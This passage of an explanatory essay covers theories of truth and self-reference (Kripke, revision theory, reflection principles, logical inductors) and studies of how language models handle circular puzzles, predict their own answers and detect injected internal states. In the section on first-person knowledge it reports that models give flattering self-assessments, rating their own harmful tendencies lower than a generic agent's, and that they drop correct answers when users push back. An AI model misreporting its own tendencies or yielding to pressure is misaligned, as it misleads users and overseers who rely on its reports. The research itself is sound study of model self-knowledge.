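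The same problem limits theories of credence. Cieśliński and colleagues consider a stronger version of their theory, in which the credence that some number is F must equal the limit, as n grows, of the credence that at least one number from 0 to n is F. Most probability textbooks assume a rule of this kind, called countable additivity. The stronger theory is consistent, and its theorems about plain mathematics are true, but McGee's argument makes it ω-inconsistent. They consider this almost as bad as inconsistency and recommend the minimal theory, which has a model with only the ordinary numbers. But the minimal theory lets an agent be certain that an endless list contains an exception while also being certain, of each member, that it is not an exception.

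### The strengthened liar

Kripke's theory classifies the liar sentence as neither true nor false, which seems to imply that it is not true. But that is what the sentence states, so it seems to be true. Philosophers call this problem the strengthened liar, or the liar's revenge.

Kripke avoids the contradiction because his language cannot express the fact that the liar lacks a truth value. In that language, "The liar is not true" is undefined, like the liar itself. Kripke states that the liar lacks a value only in the language in which he wrote his paper. If we add a predicate for "lacks a value", we can form the sentence "This sentence is false or lacks a value", which is true exactly when it is false or lacks a value. Kripke's construction then breaks down because, as with a stronger conditional, its step would no longer be monotone. Kripke admitted that something like Tarski's hierarchy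 returns at this point. Closing off the fixed point, as Campbell-Moore does, makes "The liar is not true" hold, but the truth predicate still doesn't apply to that sentence.

The revision theory has the same difficulty with "stably true". Let ρ be the sentence "ρ is not stably true in every revision sequence", and suppose that "stably true" has a fixed meaning that matches how the theory classifies sentences. If ρ is stably true in every sequence, then what it states is false at every stage, so it is stably true in none. If ρ is not stably true in every sequence, then what it states holds at every stage, so it becomes stably true in all of them. A revision theorist can treat "stably true" as another circular concept and revise it along with "true". But the revised language then has a new notion of stability, and the same argument applies to it.

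Whether this counts as a failure depends on what a theory of truth is for. Scharp (2005), in *Truth and Aletheic Paradox*, considers a theory unacceptable if it has to be stated in a substantially different language from those it describes, and concludes that truth is an inconsistent concept. A logician who only wants to describe how "true" works in some language can do so from outside and need not meet this standard. An agent that wants to describe its own reasoning has no outside language to move to, so the objection is more serious for it. (Bowen's suspended judgment leads to a similar problem, as the circuit that responds to suspension showed.)

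Reflective oracles and logical inductors avoid the difficulty by having a narrower scope. A logical inductor's language can express claims about the inductor's own probabilities, but it has no truth predicate for the whole language, so it cannot express a strengthened liar sentence. In the theory of Garrabrant and colleagues, the limiting probability that a sound set of axioms is consistent lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the inductor neither becomes certain of their consistency nor rules it out.

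### What each theory keeps

| Theory | Classical logic | Truth schema | Introspection | Trust in its own theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarski's hierarchy | Kept | Only for sentences of lower levels | Only for credences of lower levels | Each level can call lower levels true |
| Kripke's least fixed point | Dropped | φ and T⟨φ⟩ always have the same status, but the schema is undefined for ungrounded sentences | Kept if stated through the truth predicate | Cannot state that the liar lacks a value |
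| Kripke–Feferman axioms | Kept | Only "if T⟨φ⟩, then φ" in general | Kept for truth | Prove the liar and deny that it is true |
| Revision theory | Kept at each stage | Connects consecutive stages | One stage late, in the version with possible worlds | Cannot express its own "stably true" |
| Friedman–Sheard axioms | Kept | For sentences that fit Tarski's hierarchy | Dropped for truth | Sound for a limited number of rule uses, ω-inconsistent as a whole |
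| Minimal theory of credence | Kept | No truth predicate | Certainty of certainty dropped | Cannot state that the agent is certain of all it proves |
| 2013 reflection principle | Kept | No truth predicate | To any precision short of exactness | Credence 0 in its own coherence together with the principle |
| Reflective oracles | Kept | No truth predicate | To any precision, with random answers at exact ties | Not addressed, since oracles answer only questions about outputs |
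| Logical inductors | Respected in the limit | No truth predicate | Approximate, with errors that shrink over time | Consistency of sound axioms stays uncertain |

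## What language models do with circular statements and self-predictions

The theories describe ideal reasoners, and nobody built current language models to follow any of them. Experiments can still show which theory's verdicts a model's answers resemble, and how accurately models predict their own behaviour. But the results can't establish which theory is right, because a model's answer may resemble a theory's verdict only because the model failed to solve the problem.

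### Circular puzzles with one solution

*Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) tested whether models mistake circular statements for contradictory ones. The main test used 56 circular puzzles of four to six statements each. Every puzzle has exactly one consistent assignment of truth values, but Kripke's construction gives none of the statements a value, as with sentences A, B and C earlier.

The model had to classify one statement from each puzzle as true, false, underdetermined (true in some consistent assignments and false in others) or inconsistent (no consistent assignment exists). The prompt included instructions to use only the classical values and to consider all assignments. "Inconsistent" was therefore wrong for all of these 56 puzzles.

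Each puzzle had a grounded twin, in which constants replaced the references that close the loops. The constants came from the puzzle's own solution, so the right answer stayed the same. One pair looks like this:

| Statement | Circular puzzle | Grounded twin |
|---|---|---|
| A | B is true | FALSE |
| B | Either A is true or C is false, but not both | Either A is true or C is false, but not both |
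| C | B is false and D is true | TRUE and TRUE |
| D | C is true or A is true | C is true or FALSE |

In both versions, A and B are false and C and D are true. In the twin, A and C get their values in the first round of Kripke's construction, and B and D get theirs in the second. Each puzzle also had a constraint twin, which lists logically equivalent conditions on the values of A, B, C and D and contains no statements about truth.

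Bae ran four open models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.2-11B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-VL-8B, where the last number gives the approximate size in billions of parameters. On average they did as follows:

| Version | Answered correctly | Wrongly called inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Circular puzzle | 32% | 45% |
| Grounded twin | 72% | 14% |
| Constraint twin | 18% | 9% |

The models wrongly answered "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often for circular puzzles than for grounded twins, and 36.4 points more often than for constraint twins. Every model assigned the circular puzzles a higher probability per piece of text than their grounded twins, so unfamiliar text does not explain the first gap. The word "true" does not explain it either, since the gap was about as large when the puzzles described registers that are on or off.

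The gap between circular puzzles and constraint twins is harder to interpret. Bae also included 36 circular systems that have no solution. The models correctly called 64% of these inconsistent, but only 16% of their constraint twins. So the models answer "inconsistent" less often under the constraint wording, whether or not that answer is correct. Bae suggests rewriting circular rules as constraints and giving them to an external solver, instead of relying on the model alone.

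The 64% is also evidence that these models are poor at telling real contradictions from apparent ones, because they gave the same verdict on 43% of the circular systems that have at least one solution.

### Groundedness compared with convergence

Kripke's theory and the revision theory disagree about some of the 56 puzzles. None of the 56 is grounded, but 15 converge, meaning that repeated re-evaluation leads to the solution from every starting assignment. The puzzle in the table above is an example. If all four statements start as false, the true statements are B after the first re-evaluation, A and B after the second, A and D after the third, and C and D from the fourth on. The other 15 starting assignments also lead to the solution within four steps. The revision theory therefore counts C and D as stably true, while Kripke's least fixed point gives them no value.

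If the models' errors followed the revision theory, these 15 puzzles should have caused few more errors than the grounded twins. This was not the case in three of the four models:

| Model | 15 converging puzzles called inconsistent | Other 41 puzzles | Grounded twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 57% | 63% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 53% | 56% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 55% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10% | 13% | 1% |

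Llama-3.2-11B often called even the grounded twins inconsistent, so its results are a poor test. The rate averaged about 41% across the models for converging puzzles, 47% for the others and 14% for grounded twins. Convergence made little difference to the rate, but grounding lowered it substantially. The models' errors thus follow something closer to Kripke's groundedness than to stability under revision.

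This evidence is suggestive at best. Bae made the comparison after seeing the main results and labels it exploratory. The comparison also sorts puzzles by whether every statement converges, but a revision theorist would check only the statement in the question, which may settle even if others in the puzzle keep cycling.

All 56 puzzles contain loops and are ungrounded, so the results can't distinguish a model that reacts to ungroundedness from one that reacts to any loop. A smaller set of English sentences separates the two properties by comparing grounded and ungrounded self-reference with the same correct answer. Models called the ungrounded sentences "inconsistent" 23.4 points more often. Most of this difference came from sentences that describe themselves as both true and false. Such a sentence is false, but its content is a contradiction, which could explain the verdict regardless of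 groundedness. Qwen called all eight of these sentences inconsistent, although it classified every liar and every truth-teller correctly. For the ungrounded sentences that are true, the difference was only 9.4 points and came from a single model.

Even if the models do respond to groundedness, they often treat these statements as paradoxical by answering "inconsistent". Kripke would call the statements ungrounded but not paradoxical, because the puzzles' solutions are fixed points.

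The results may not apply to stronger systems. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and Bae did not test closed models or models specialised in reasoning. Qwen, the most accurate of the four, solved 64% of the circular puzzles and wrongly labelled only 13% of them inconsistent. A puzzle with six statements has 64 possible assignments of true and false, so a model that reliably checked them all would not make this mistake.

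### Looking for the answer inside the model

Bae also examined the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. Bae used 128 arithmetic statements, half true and half false, to find a "truth direction" in each layer by subtracting the average hidden state for the false statements from the average for the true ones. Bae then scored new hidden states by how far they pointed in that direction, using only layers where it reliably separated true from false arithmetic statements that had not been used to compute it. Each puzzle was scored at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

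For the grounded twins, a puzzle whose answer was "true" scored higher than one whose answer was "false" in 69% to 85% of pairs, depending on the model. For the circular puzzles, this happened in 44% to 51% of pairs, which is no better than chance. The correct answer could therefore be partly read from the hidden state for grounded puzzles but not for circular ones. The model could still have had information about the answers to the circular puzzles in a form that a single direction cannot detect.

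Three related predictions failed. Bae expected hidden states to change more between late layers for circular puzzles, as they might if a model kept revising an unsettled value, but the pooled test showed no such difference. Bae also expected the models' attention to spread more widely over the text, but the measured difference was tiny and in the opposite direction.

The third prediction was that constraint twins would resemble grounded twins internally. Instead, they resembled the circular puzzles on the truth direction, with the answer readable in only 52% to 60% of pairs. The models seldom called constraint twins inconsistent, so an unreadable answer alone is not enough to make a model call a puzzle inconsistent. Bae concludes that the puzzle must also contain statements that refer to one another's truth, in addition to having an unsettled value. However, the hidden states did not reliably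 predict individual errors. Circular puzzles that were called inconsistent had lower scores than other circular puzzles in two models, similar scores in one and higher scores in Gemma.

### Predicting one's own answers

An agent that predicts itself also needs to know how it behaves. Most research on whether language models know this follows *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). In its experiments, a model was shown a prompt and asked a hypothetical question about how it would answer, such as what the second character of its answer would be. The model had to reply without first writing out its reasoning. *Looking Inward* compared this prediction with the model's actual answer to the prompt in a separate session. Unlike the forecaster's announcement about the light, the prediction cannot change the outcome, because it is not included in the second session.

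Before any special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. On kinds of task not included in the training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, and Llama 70B's rose from 26.4% to 48.5%.

To test whether a model knows anything about itself that an observer could not learn, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama predicted itself 17 points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama, although GPT-4o was more capable. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions also shifted towards the new behaviour. Binder and colleagues took these results as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has access to information about itself that outsiders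 do not. A plausible mechanism is that the model internally works out its answer to the hypothetical prompt and then reports a property of that answer. The method failed on longer tasks such as writing a story.

Later tests of privileged access disagree:

- Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, used no special training and found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. In one task, GPT 5.2 had to predict, without reasoning, which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the same dilemmas were.
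- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. A model trained on the other's behaviour did just as well as one trained on its own.
- The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Their judgements matched the probabilities they themselves assigned to the sentences no better than those of other models. The survey calls the evidence as a whole mixed.
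- Another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), cites a finding that models estimate the randomness setting of their own output no better than that of other models.

Models did not predict their own behavior well in one set of tests. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested whether models could predict which words they would associate with a given word, whether they would answer a request, and which of four questions they would find hardest. Guessing would give 50%. The best model, o4-mini, averaged 73%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 50% despite high scores on ordinary benchmarks. Models that reason at length answered more of the questions correctly than models that do not (88.2% against 80.1%), but were no better at ranking the questions by difficulty (68.3% against 68.7%).

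### Detecting changes to internal states

A more direct test of self-knowledge is to alter a model's hidden states and check whether it reports the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activity pattern associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a Claude model's hidden states while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

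Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass this test by noticing that something is unusual, without knowing that the change is internal. They added trials that left the hidden states alone but included a line in the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected real injections at rates above chance, often reported these trials as injections too. The models still could not tell the two cases apart when given a third option for manipulation through the prompt. The experiment could not include the Claude models that Lindsey used, so it weakens the interpretation of the earlier result only indirectly.

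Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. A simple classifier that saw only the input, before any layer had processed it, predicted the labels about as well as the models did, so success in those experiments does not require access to hidden states. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but leave open whether models can introspect.

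The experiments therefore give no reason to assume that current language models have the near-exact self-knowledge that the 2013 reflection principle describes, or that a logical inductor has in the limit, even for questions without a paradox.

### General knowledge in the first person

Many questions about an AI system concern its general tendencies more than its next answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often twelve models behaved in certain ways across nine evaluations. For example, they measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when a user pushed back, for each of many school and university subjects. They then correlated these rates with various predictions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

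| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's own report, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own report, after seeing its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Its own report, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its report about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
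| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its tendencies no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The word "you" did make the answers more flattering. When a high rate of a behavior would be harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better than the smaller models at reporting their own tendencies, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a small improvement.

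This is consistent with the 2024 result, because the two studies measured different things. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the earlier training and found that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while the correlation for its general tendencies barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model can work out its answer to one prompt while processing the question, but that it never processes hundreds of prompts at once and so can't work out its behaviour across them in the same way.

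### Training that changes the behaviour it describes

The obvious remedy is to train a model on its own behavioural record. But the training changes the model, so the record may no longer describe it. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. The fixed point would be a model whose behaviour, after training on a record, matches that same record. They carried out one round of training on four models, using a measure of how readily each model agrees:

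| Model | Self-prediction before training | Afterwards, compared with new behaviour | Afterwards, compared with the old record | Shift in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models predicted themselves better after training. Gemma hardly changed and came close to a fixed point in a single round. Qwen's predictions fitted its earlier recorded behaviour better than its new behaviour. The gains were narrow and did not carry over consistently to other evaluations.

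Whether repeating the process would converge depends, as with repeated forecasts, on how strongly the new behaviour responds to a change in the record, which one round cannot show. The process could converge even after a large first shift. Suppose every round starts from the same original model, and training shifts its behaviour by the same amount whatever the record contains. The second round would then use a record of the shifted behaviour and produce exactly that behaviour, so the process would reach a fixed point at once. Testing for convergence would take at least one more round for each model.

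### The missing test of self-defeating questions

No published experiment appears to have put explicitly self-defeating questions to the frontier models of 2026, such as "Will you answer this question with 'no'?", to which both "yes" and "no" are wrong. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) gave GPT, Claude and Gemini models 50 paradoxical tasks, such as proving that circles are squares while admitting that they differ. It measured whether the models reported an inner conflict, not how they dealt with the paradox.

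A direct test could use the light with a threshold of 0.8, where the theories give different numbers. Researchers would ask a model for the probability that the number in its reply will be below 0.8, and repeat the question in many separate sessions. Replies of exactly 0.8 would match the reflection principle, and replies just below 0.8 would suggest that the model keeps its error small. A mixture of 0 and 1 would resemble the revision rule that copies the last outcome. The number a model writes may differ from the probability implied by its word choices, so researchers would need to record both.
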